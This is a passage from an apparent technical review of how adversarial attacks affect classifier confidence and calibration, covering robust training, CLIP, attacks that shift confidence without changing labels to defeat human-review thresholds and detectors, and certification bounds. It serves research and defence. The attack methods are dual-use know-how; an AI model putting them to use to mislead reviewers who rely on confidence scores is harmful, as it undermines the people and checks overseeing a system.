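| Very high temperature | 89.0% | 50.0% | 39 points | 25.2% | 50.0% | 25 points |

All three versions give the same answers. The low-temperature version has a smaller calibration gap under attack than the ordinary one (41 points, down from 66) only because its saturated probabilities hindered the attack's search, as with Textfooler. The high-temperature version has the smallest gap under attack, but its confidence is practically the same for every review, so it doesn't help find the errors.

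### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) made the largest direct comparison in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They paired each of 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with a network of the same architecture that had no adversarial training. They recorded average confidence separately for right and wrong answers on unaltered images, images attacked with PGD and images attacked with Square Attack.

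The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. Under PGD, they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The robust networks were less confident overall, and even under PGD their average confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100. The table gives the average calibration error of the CIFAR-10 networks, which was much lower for the robust ones.

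| Networks | Unaltered images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The value of 0.67 on unaltered images cannot be an ECE of the usual kind. The gap in an overconfident bin is at most the bin's error rate, and in an underconfident bin it is at most 100% minus the average confidence. The ECE therefore cannot exceed the sum of these two quantities over all images. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with an error rate of 8.9% and an average confidence of 94.9%, could not have an ECE above 14%. Grabinski and colleagues define a more general error,

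$$\text{ECE}_q = \Bigl(\text{average of } \bigl|\text{acc} - \text{conf}\bigr|^q\Bigr)^{1/q},$$

which equals the ordinary one for *q* = 1 and approaches the largest gap in any bin as *q* grows. A large *q* could explain the published values. The ranking of the two groups may still be right, but the numbers are not comparable with ECEs from other papers.

Their main claim is about overconfidence, which they define as the average confidence on wrong answers, *o*. Its counterpart is underconfidence, *u*, the average shortfall from 100% on right answers. If *A* is the accuracy, then

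$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} = (1 - A)\,o - A\,u.$$

Grabinski and colleagues say that both *o* and *u* should ideally be zero, which is a stricter demand than calibration. A classifier that gives 80% confidence to every image and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, with *o* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.2. Reducing *o* can make calibration worse if *u* rises too far. This fits their finding that adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on unaltered images.

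In some pairs, the robust network had both adversarial training and extra data that its ordinary counterpart lacked, and the extra data could itself improve calibration.

Under PGD, the robust networks' confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the ordinary networks' confidence did not. The two groups did about equally well on unaltered images, and Grabinski and colleagues conclude that they also did under Square Attack. They take this as a sign that adversarially trained networks overfit the attacks used in training. Another explanation is that Square Attack, as they describe it, stops when the label changes, so the resulting images would lie close to the decision boundary, where even an ordinary network has low confidence.

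They also warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%. When accuracy is zero, ECE equals the average confidence. A ten-class network that gets everything wrong at 10% confidence therefore has an ECE of 10%, which may be better than that of a far more useful network.

### A broader comparison with the opposite result

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, evaluated 326 ImageNet classifiers and reached a different conclusion about adversarial training. They first reproduced the earlier finding on a similar set of networks: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-50, each with an adversarially trained counterpart. The average ECE was 0.272 for the ordinary networks and 0.088 for the adversarially trained ones.

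They then compared 11 pairs from a wider range of architectures. The average calibration error was 0.0056 for the ordinary networks and 0.0068 for the adversarially trained ones. The difference was significant only at their weakest threshold (p < 0.2), so chance could easily have produced it. This result is too weak to support their summary that adversarial training "impairs calibration", though it does not show an improvement either. Across all 326 networks, they found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration.

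Both results can hold because the comparisons used different networks and different measures. Only two of the 11 pairs were ResNets, and the others were transformers and ConvNeXts, a newer kind of convolutional network. The errors are much smaller because Hesse and colleagues took the geometric mean of the ECE and the adaptive calibration error. The latter usually averages over the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, most of which are close to zero and so have tiny gaps.

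Adversarial training tends to produce smaller logit margins and lower confidence, which improves calibration in an overconfident network but worsens it in one that was already calibrated or underconfident. Overconfidence alone cannot raise a network's ECE above its error rate, and ordinary ResNets of the three types in the first comparison typically misclassify about a quarter of ImageNet images. Their average ECE of 0.272 therefore suggests that at least one of them was strongly underconfident. If so, the robust ResNets' lower ECE is partly due to the unusual calibration of the networks they were compared with.

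Hesse and colleagues measured calibration only on unaltered images, so their result does not contradict what Grabinski and colleagues found under PGD. A network can be underconfident on unaltered images and overconfident on attacked ones. Suppose a robust network averages 60% confidence and 75% accuracy on unaltered images, and 55% confidence and 45% accuracy under attack. It is then 15 points underconfident on the unaltered images and 10 points overconfident on the attacked ones. Lowering the temperature would raise its confidence on both, which would reduce the underconfidence but make the overconfidence worse.

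### Teaching confidence to fall

Adversarial training normally trains a model to be highly confident in the right class everywhere within the perturbation budget. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead trains it to be less confident as the perturbation grows, so that the system can reject low-confidence inputs.

Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images with their usual labels. For the other half, an attack looks for the change δ within the budget ε that gives any wrong class the highest confidence. The target for the altered image mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all *K* classes:

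$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,y + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\!\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}.$$

This is label smoothing that gets stronger as the change to the image grows. With ten classes, the target for the right class is 91% when the change is a hundredth of the budget, 41% at a tenth and 10% at half or more. If the budget is 0.03, or about 8/255, a tenth of it is less than one step on the 8-bit colour scale, so confidence must drop while the image is still very close to the original.

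Stutz and colleagues expect the low confidence to continue beyond the budget, since nothing trains the network to favour a class there. High confidence in one class is harder to extend, because a large enough change could produce a genuine image of another class. They illustrate the conflict with two points exactly ε apart with different labels. Ordinary adversarial training requires each point's label to apply at the other point too, so the best classifier always misclassifies the rarer point. With the new targets, λ is zero at distance ε, so the altered copies favour neither class and the unaltered points determine both labels.

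After training, the researchers chose a confidence threshold that accepted 99% of the correctly classified unaltered images. The threshold was about 0.6 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They then attacked the network by maximising its confidence in wrong classes, and counted an error if any altered version of an image was both misclassified and accepted. The first column of results in the table gives error rates when the network classified every image. The other columns give error rates after thresholding, where every method could reject images. Training used only the first kind of attack, with no value changed by more than 0.03.

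| Dataset and training | Unaltered, none rejected | Largest change 0.03 | Largest change 0.06 | Euclidean length 2 | Up to 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 3.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 83.7% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 3.4% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% | 73.6% |
| SVHN, falling confidence | 2.9% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.7% |
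| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.6% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10, falling confidence | 10.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 23.0% |

The method was most clearly better than adversarial training against attacks that neither had included in training, such as changes to a few pixels. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images much less. Against the attack used in training, it did better than adversarial training on SVHN but slightly worse on CIFAR-10. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, had an error of only 43.5% on CIFAR-10 against this attack, although its network was about ten times as large.

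The researchers also started from random noise and searched nearby for images that produced high confidence. The new networks accepted none of the resulting images on any dataset, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks accepted more than 70%. This fits the expectation that low confidence would extend far from real images.

These error rates may still be too low. On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues used seven attacks with 84 restarts in total. The best single run produced an error of 23.6% on their network, but taking the most damaging result for each image raised it to 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. They conclude that their network is harder to attack. However, when separate runs succeed on different images, more runs may well find further errors, as happened with the squeezed digit networks. Their training also makes the output almost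 flat near the edge of the budget, so the gradients there give an attack little guidance.

The measure also counts a rejection as a success for the defence. If the system rejects an altered photograph that still plainly shows a cat, the measure records no error. That may be acceptable where a person can check the rejected images, but an attacker who wants to stop the system from classifying the image would have succeeded.

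### Vision-language models

CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, can classify images without training on the specific classes. A user describes each class in words, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the image with every description. Each logit is the cosine similarity between image and description, a number from −1 to 1, divided by a learned temperature. If this temperature is 0.01, a difference of 0.05 in similarity gives a logit margin of 5, so modest changes in similarity can produce high confidence.

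Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language models were poorly calibrated on ImageNet even without an attack. In 24 comparisons with ordinary classifiers built on the same kind of image network, their average calibration error, on the same combined measure as before, was 0.0337, compared with 0.0044 for the ordinary classifiers.

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured CLIP's accuracy and uncertainty under attack on 16 datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet and satellite images. The attacks used up to 100 steps and a budget of only 1/255. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the softmax output, −Σ *p*_k ln *p*_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. On most datasets, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack each lowered both accuracy and uncertainty.

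They also tested a remedy. It fine-tunes the image part of CLIP on attacked images, with a penalty that keeps the output for an attacked image close to the output for the original. The penalty compares more than the softmax probabilities. From the similarity *s*_k to each description, it computes a positive amount of "evidence" for the class,

$$\alpha_k = e^{(s_k + 1)/0.07}.$$

Dividing each α_k by their sum gives softmax probabilities at a temperature of 0.07. The sum rises when the image becomes more similar to all the descriptions at once, but the division removes this information. The α values also define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, which becomes narrower as the sum grows. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the Dirichlet distributions of the attacked and original images, which measures how far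 one distribution departs from the other.

The next table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets. All the fine-tuned versions were trained on attacked images. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255, using only its two gradient-based parts.

| Version of CLIP | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 43.8% | 28.7% |
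| Penalty on softmax outputs, better direction | 45.0% | 29.1% |
| Penalty on evidence, attacked relative to original | 54.2% | 30.6% |
| Penalty on evidence, original relative to attacked | 36.7% | 24.4% |

Another table in the paper lists the original model's accuracy under AutoAttack as 5.6% instead of 0.5%, but accuracy collapses either way. Lu and colleagues attribute the small benefit of the softmax penalty to the information that softmax discards. The last row complicates this explanation. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and reversing that order made the evidence penalty worse than no penalty, even though it used the same information.

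They report that their method made uncertainty higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones, and gave a lower ECE than the competing methods under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255. But the penalty pulls the output for an attacked image towards the output for the original, which does not directly optimise calibration. Accuracy at this budget fell from 45.2% on unaltered images to 20.7% under attack, so matching the two outputs exactly would leave the confidence unchanged after more than half of the right answers had become wrong. Grabinski and colleagues' warning about interpreting ECE also applies at an accuracy this low.

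## Attacks on the confidence score and provable limits

An attacker can change a classifier's confidence without changing the predicted class, and an operator who monitors accuracy would not notice. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) describe four such attacks in *Calibration Attacks* and test them on image classifiers. Other researchers have tried to prove bounds on the damage any such attack could do within a given perturbation budget.

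### Four ways to move the confidence

All four attacks must keep the original predicted class *k*. The underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities, and the overconfidence attack minimises the amount by which the highest one falls short of 1. If *m* is the logit margin, the runner-up's probability is *p*_k e^−m, so the two quantities to minimise are

$$M_{\text{under}} = p_k\,(1 - e^{-m}), \qquad M_{\text{over}} = 1 - p_k.$$

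The first is zero when the margin is zero, so the underconfidence attack pushes the input towards a tie between two classes. The second falls as the gap between the top logit and the others grows. With two classes it equals 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin, so the attack that minimises it enlarges the margin.

The other two attacks raise confidence on some inputs and lower it on others. The maximum miscalibration attack raises the confidence of wrong answers and lowers that of right ones, so the attacker has to know the correct labels. The random confidence attack draws a target between 1/*K* and 100% for each input, where *K* is the number of classes, and moves the confidence towards it. The resulting values look less extreme, but they provide almost no information about whether an answer is right.

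None of this depends on the exponential in softmax, because a defender who reported the raw margin, or any other score that rises with it, would give the attacker the same target. Language models can also state their confidence in words, such as "I am 90% sure", and that number doesn't come from a softmax over answer classes. If an attacker can change it by rewording the question, replacing softmax would not prevent the attack.

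### What happens to human review

Suppose a classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, and a system accepts its answer when the confidence is at least 90% and sends all other cases to a reviewer, who corrects any mistakes. Suppose also that, without an attack, 150 cases go to the reviewer, including 40 of the 50 wrong answers.

| Attack | Classifier's accuracy | Cases sent to the reviewer | Wrong answers the reviewer sees | Wrong answers accepted |
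|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 150 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers raised above 90% | 95% | 110 | 0 | 50 |
| Right answers lowered below 90% | 95% | 990 | 40 | 10 |
| Both | 95% | 950 | 0 | 50 |

The classifier's accuracy is the same in every row. In the second row, the system lets through five times as many errors as in the first, and the reviewer's workload falls. In the third, the reviewer has to check nearly everything and may become slower or less careful. In the last, the reviewer checks 950 right answers and no wrong ones.

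An attacker may need only a small change to raise the confidence score. With two classes, raising it from 88% to 91% takes an increase of 0.32 in the logit margin.

### Calibration error before and after

Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), both of which they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and a collection of German traffic signs. They used 500 test images from each dataset and repeated the experiment on three separately trained copies of each network.

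Their main attack adapts Square Attack, the random search described earlier. It keeps a change only if the objective improves and the predicted class stays the same. The attack could change each input value by up to 0.05, or about 13/255, which is larger than the current standard limit for CIFAR-10. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), with the average confidence in brackets.

| Attack | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, traffic signs |
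|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% (91.6%) | 6.4% (88.2%) | 1.9% (98.0%) |
| Underconfidence | 54.0% (46.5%) | 57.2% (40.4%) | 39.6% (59.1%) |
| Overconfidence | 12.4% (99.6%) | 4.3% (97.4%) | 2.9% (99.8%) |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6% (50.2%) | 61.6% (43.1%) | 41.9% (59.7%) |
| Random confidence | 55.8% (51.4%) | 54.9% (47.1%) | 39.9% (59.9%) |
| *Accuracy* | *88.1%* | *93.5%* | *97.2%* |

The ECE understates the harm done by the overconfidence attack. When every answer has a confidence near 100%, the ECE is close to the error rate, which is low for an accurate network. The attack even improved the ViT's calibration on CIFAR-100, because that network had been underconfident. But a reviewer who relies on confidence can no longer find the errors. In the human-review example, this attack would do more harm than the underconfidence attack, despite its far lower ECE.

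In theory, maximum miscalibration could go further. If a classifier with accuracy *q* gave every wrong answer a confidence of 100% and every right answer only 1/*K*, its ECE would be

$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K},$$

or 99% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet. Obadinma and colleagues say that their attack fell short of this because they limited it to 1,000 iterations. The objective is probably a bigger reason, at least on CIFAR-100. It is satisfied by a tie between two classes, which can leave the confidence near 50%, while reaching 1/*K* would take a tie between all hundred. If every right answer stopped at exactly 50%, the ECE would be 1 − *q*/2, or 56%, close to the measured 60.6%. The researchers also found that the error had nearly levelled off after 500 iterations. An attacker who pulled several classes up together could therefore probably do more damage.

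Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images on which the ResNet had about 80% confidence, lowering it by ten points took 6.5 queries on average and raising it by ten took 9.8. The shape of softmax explains some of this difference. With two classes, going from 80% to 70% changes the margin by 0.54 and going from 80% to 90% changes it by 0.81, which is the same 1.5 ratio as the query counts. For the ViT, however, raising confidence took more than six times as many queries as lowering it, so the shape of softmax cannot be the only cause.

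The researchers also tried a white-box version, based on ten steps of PGD. It was often weaker than the random search, and its underconfidence attack on the CIFAR-100 ResNet reached an ECE of only 21.3%. PGD's steps tended to change the label, and the researchers had to discard most of each update to prevent this. An attacker who knows the gradients can also run the random search, so PGD's weaker results do not mean that the extra knowledge is useless.

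Detectors built for ordinary adversarial examples were less effective against attacks on confidence. One detector, which examines the frequencies in an image, perfectly separated unaltered CIFAR-100 images from those altered by the usual Square Attack (AUROC 1.00). Its AUROC fell to 0.71 for the underconfidence version of the attack and 0.52, almost chance, for the overconfidence version. It still reached 0.94 on overconfident images made with PGD, so how hard an attack is to detect depends on its method as well as its goal.

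### Attacks on uncertainty estimates

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that Galil and El-Yaniv used the idea of maximum miscalibration in 2021, before it had that name. They raised the confidence of wrong answers and lowered that of right ones, which worsened the Brier score without changing accuracy. In the form used here, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One application at risk is lending, where a bank may use the confidence to estimate a customer's risk and set the price of a loan.

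Emde and colleagues generalise this attack. Their version raises or lowers the cross-entropy loss, computed for either the true class or the predicted one, without changing the prediction. The table shows its effect on ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, with a budget of only 2/255. The calibration error is a version of ECE with the same number of images in each bin.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
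|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Raise the loss for the true class | 47.2% | 11.6% |
| Raise the loss for the predicted class | 25.2% | 13.5% |
| Lower the loss for the predicted class | 23.7% | 0.9% |
| Lower the loss for the true class | 1.1% | 7.4% |

Raising the loss for the true class was by far the most damaging attack on the ordinary network. It lowers the network's confidence in right answers. On a wrong answer, it takes probability from the true class, and some of that probability can go to the class the network already ranks highest.

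Adversarial training limited the damage, but the network started from a higher error. It was evidently underconfident, since raising its confidence in its predictions, right or wrong, cut the calibration error from 9.0% to 0.9%. This did not make any image easier to classify.

The last row covers what some researchers call inverse adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to lower the loss instead of raising it. Here they made the ordinary network look better calibrated than it was. With a slightly larger budget of 3/255, the same attack raised the calibration error to 10.6%, so the improvement depended on the size of the change. A calibration error that stays low or falls therefore does not prove that nobody has tampered with the inputs.

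An attacker may also want the operator to notice the miscalibration. A bank that monitors calibration and sees it collapse may withdraw the model for investigation. Emde and colleagues point out that this amounts to a denial of service, and that a defence protecting only the labels would not prevent it.

### How the tested defences did

Obadinma and colleagues tested a range of defences against maximum miscalibration, including two of their own. The table gives results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

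| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before the attack | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 5.2% | 60.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 3.5% | 43.1% |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Outputs that mislead the search | 88.0% | 3.8% | 22.5% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1% | 21.8% |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on unaltered images but did not help under attack. Three highly ranked robust networks from RobustBench already had calibration errors of 14% to 19% before the attack, which rose to 21% to 25% after it, and their accuracy was below 70%.

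Compression scaling, one of the researchers' own methods, had the lowest ECE after the attack in most of their tests. It assumes that the classifier is usually right and that an attack mostly lowers its confidence. It therefore maps all confidences into the top three or four of 15 bins, so every answer gets a confidence of at least 80% or 73%, respectively. The attack then cannot push the average confidence far below the accuracy of a network that is right 88% of the time.

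Compression scaling improves ECE more than it improves the confidence scores themselves. Assigning every answer a confidence of 88% would give an even lower ECE but would be useless to a reviewer. Compression scaling also largely preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, so wrong answers that the attack has moved above right ones mostly stay there. Obadinma and colleagues expect such changes in ranking to be uncommon, because raising confidence takes many queries. But their overconfidence attack raised the average confidence on CIFAR-100 to 99.6%. About 12% of the answers were wrong, so the average confidence of those wrong answers must have been at least 96%.

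The defence in the fifth row, an existing method called Adversarial Attack on Attackers, slightly modifies the logits so that an attacker who relies on queries searches in the wrong direction. Its low ECE may therefore reflect a failed search, as with gradient masking. An attacker could avoid this by making the images on a different network. Underconfident images made on the ViT with PGD lowered the average confidence of an undefended ResNet from 91.6% to 72.9%, without any queries to the ResNet. A defence that changes the outputs only slightly would probably not undo a drop of that size.

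### Bounding the confidence on one input

These tests show only what particular attacks achieved. Certification instead aims to prove a limit that holds for every possible change within the budget. Emde and colleagues build on randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an input, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most frequent class. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p*_A and *p*_B are the shares of copies that fall into the most frequent class and the runner-up, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

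$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. A change of this length spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would move each value by about 1.5/255.

A similar result limits the confidence. The smoothed confidence *z* is the softmax probability of the predicted class, averaged over the noisy copies. After any change of length *R* or less, it must stay between

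$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

For a confidence of 90%, the formula gives these ranges:

| Noise σ | Radius *R* | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 81% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 61% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 78% | 96% |

Stronger noise narrows the range, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Because nobody can compute *z* exactly in practice, Emde and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and widen the range to allow for sampling error. Each bound can still fail, with a probability they set at 0.1%. Running the network 100,000 times per image would be too slow for most uses.

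The attacks can still harm a smoothed classifier. Obadinma and colleagues tested smoothing on 100 CIFAR-100 images and found that the certified lower limits on confidence hardly differed between attacked and original images. But the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy fell from 74% on the originals to 59% on the images attacked to lower confidence. The attack had left the original network's labels unchanged, but it had probably moved the images so close to a decision boundary that noise could push them across it.

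### From single inputs to calibration error

The next step is to find the combination of confidences, each within its own range, that makes calibration worst. This is easy for the Brier score. The labels cannot change, so the score is worst when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer has its highest. Emde and colleagues prove that no other combination within the ranges gives a higher score.

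ECE is harder, because a right and a wrong answer in the same bin partly cancel. Suppose a right answer can have any confidence from 76% to 92%, a wrong one any from 70% to 90%, and the bins are 50–75% and 75–100%. The worst case for the Brier score is 76% and 90%. Both answers are then in the upper bin, and the ECE is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|(1 - 0.76) + (0 - 0.90)\bigr| = 33\%.$$

If the wrong answer has a confidence of 74% instead, it falls into the lower bin and the calibration errors no longer cancel. The ECE rises to (0.24 + 0.74)/2, or 49%, even though the confidence in the wrong answer has fallen.

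Finding the worst case therefore requires choosing a bin and a confidence for every input at the same time. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it numerically. Their solver found errors up to about 20 percentage points higher than a simpler gradient-based method did. But it may miss the true maximum, so they call the result an approximate certificate. The ECE figure is thus only the worst case that the search found, whereas the Brier bound is proven, apart from sampling error.

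They also fine-tuned networks to reduce this worst case, using inputs altered to maximise either the Brier score or the ECE. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for networks whose certified accuracy, the share of images they provably still classify correctly, was within three points of the best. The last column shows the result from the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning.

| Radius | Even change per value | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, adversarial training | Worst ECE found, calibration training |
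|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2/255 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.9/255 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3/255 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 4.6/255 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The limit is informative at the smallest radius, but at a radius of 0.5 it allows an ECE of more than 40% even after the extra training, which is too loose to justify relying on the confidence. Moving every value by the standard 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, which is larger than every radius in the table. The calibration figures also exclude images whose label the method could not certify at the given radius, and these may be the most vulnerable to attack.

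The new training clearly helped at the two larger radii. Part of the gain could come from choosing the best of many fine-tuned networks, though the researchers report that extra fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training did not calibrate the networks as well. On ImageNet the improvement was only one or two points.

### CalCErt and medical images

A newer method avoids both the noise and the extra training. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, start from any trained classifier and bound the calibration error of each confidence bin separately. For bin *k*, the bound is

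$$\text{Cal}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\,m_k}} + L_k R.$$

Cal_k is the gap between accuracy and confidence on unaltered images. The second term allows for sampling error, given *m*_k images and a permitted failure rate α of 5%. *L*_k is meant to be the fastest rate at which the confidence of any image in the bin can change, and *R* is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. With a gap of 4 percentage points, 100 images, a rate of 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, the bound is 4 + 13.6 + 5, or about 23 percentage points. The bound excludes images close enough to the edge of a bin that a perturbation could move them out of it.

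Two of these terms are too weak for a proof. Fillioux and colleagues estimate *L*_k from the size of the gradient at each original image, which they call a first-order approximation. A network can be flat at an image and steep a short distance away, as some of the networks with logit penalties were, and the confidence could then change much more than the bound allows. The second term is also supposed to cover changes in accuracy under attack, but the inequality behind it covers only random sampling. In a bin of 100 images with 90% accuracy, an attacker who turned 30 right answers into wrong ones would lower the accuracy by 30 points, more than twice what the term allows. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not guarantee accuracy, but the bound on calibration requires a limit on how much accuracy can change.

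The tests of the method used 11 collections of medical images, including blood cells, skin lesions and retinal scans, with random noise and four attacks. The radius of 0.1 is very small. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels, shifts each value by about half a step on the 8-bit scale, and by less in a larger image.

On the eight datasets with similar training and test images, the bound held for 95% to 99% of the bins of a ResNet-18 and for 90% to 99% of the bins of two of the three vision transformers. Two simpler methods measure the error on perturbed images and use it as the limit, which held for less than half of the bins. The bound is clearly better, but a valid certificate with a failure rate of 5% should not fail in a tenth of the bins under ordinary attacks such as FGSM and PGD.

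The bounds are also loose. For the ResNet-18, they differed from the measured error by an average of 0.44 to 0.59, depending on the attack, so a bin with a true error of 10% might get a limit of 54% or more. On the three collections of organ scans, where the training and test images differ, the bounds were closer to the measured errors but held for only 23% to 57% of the ResNet's bins. Fillioux and colleagues call their work an exploratory first step. For now, the method is better seen as a cautious estimate of calibration under small perturbations than as a guarantee.
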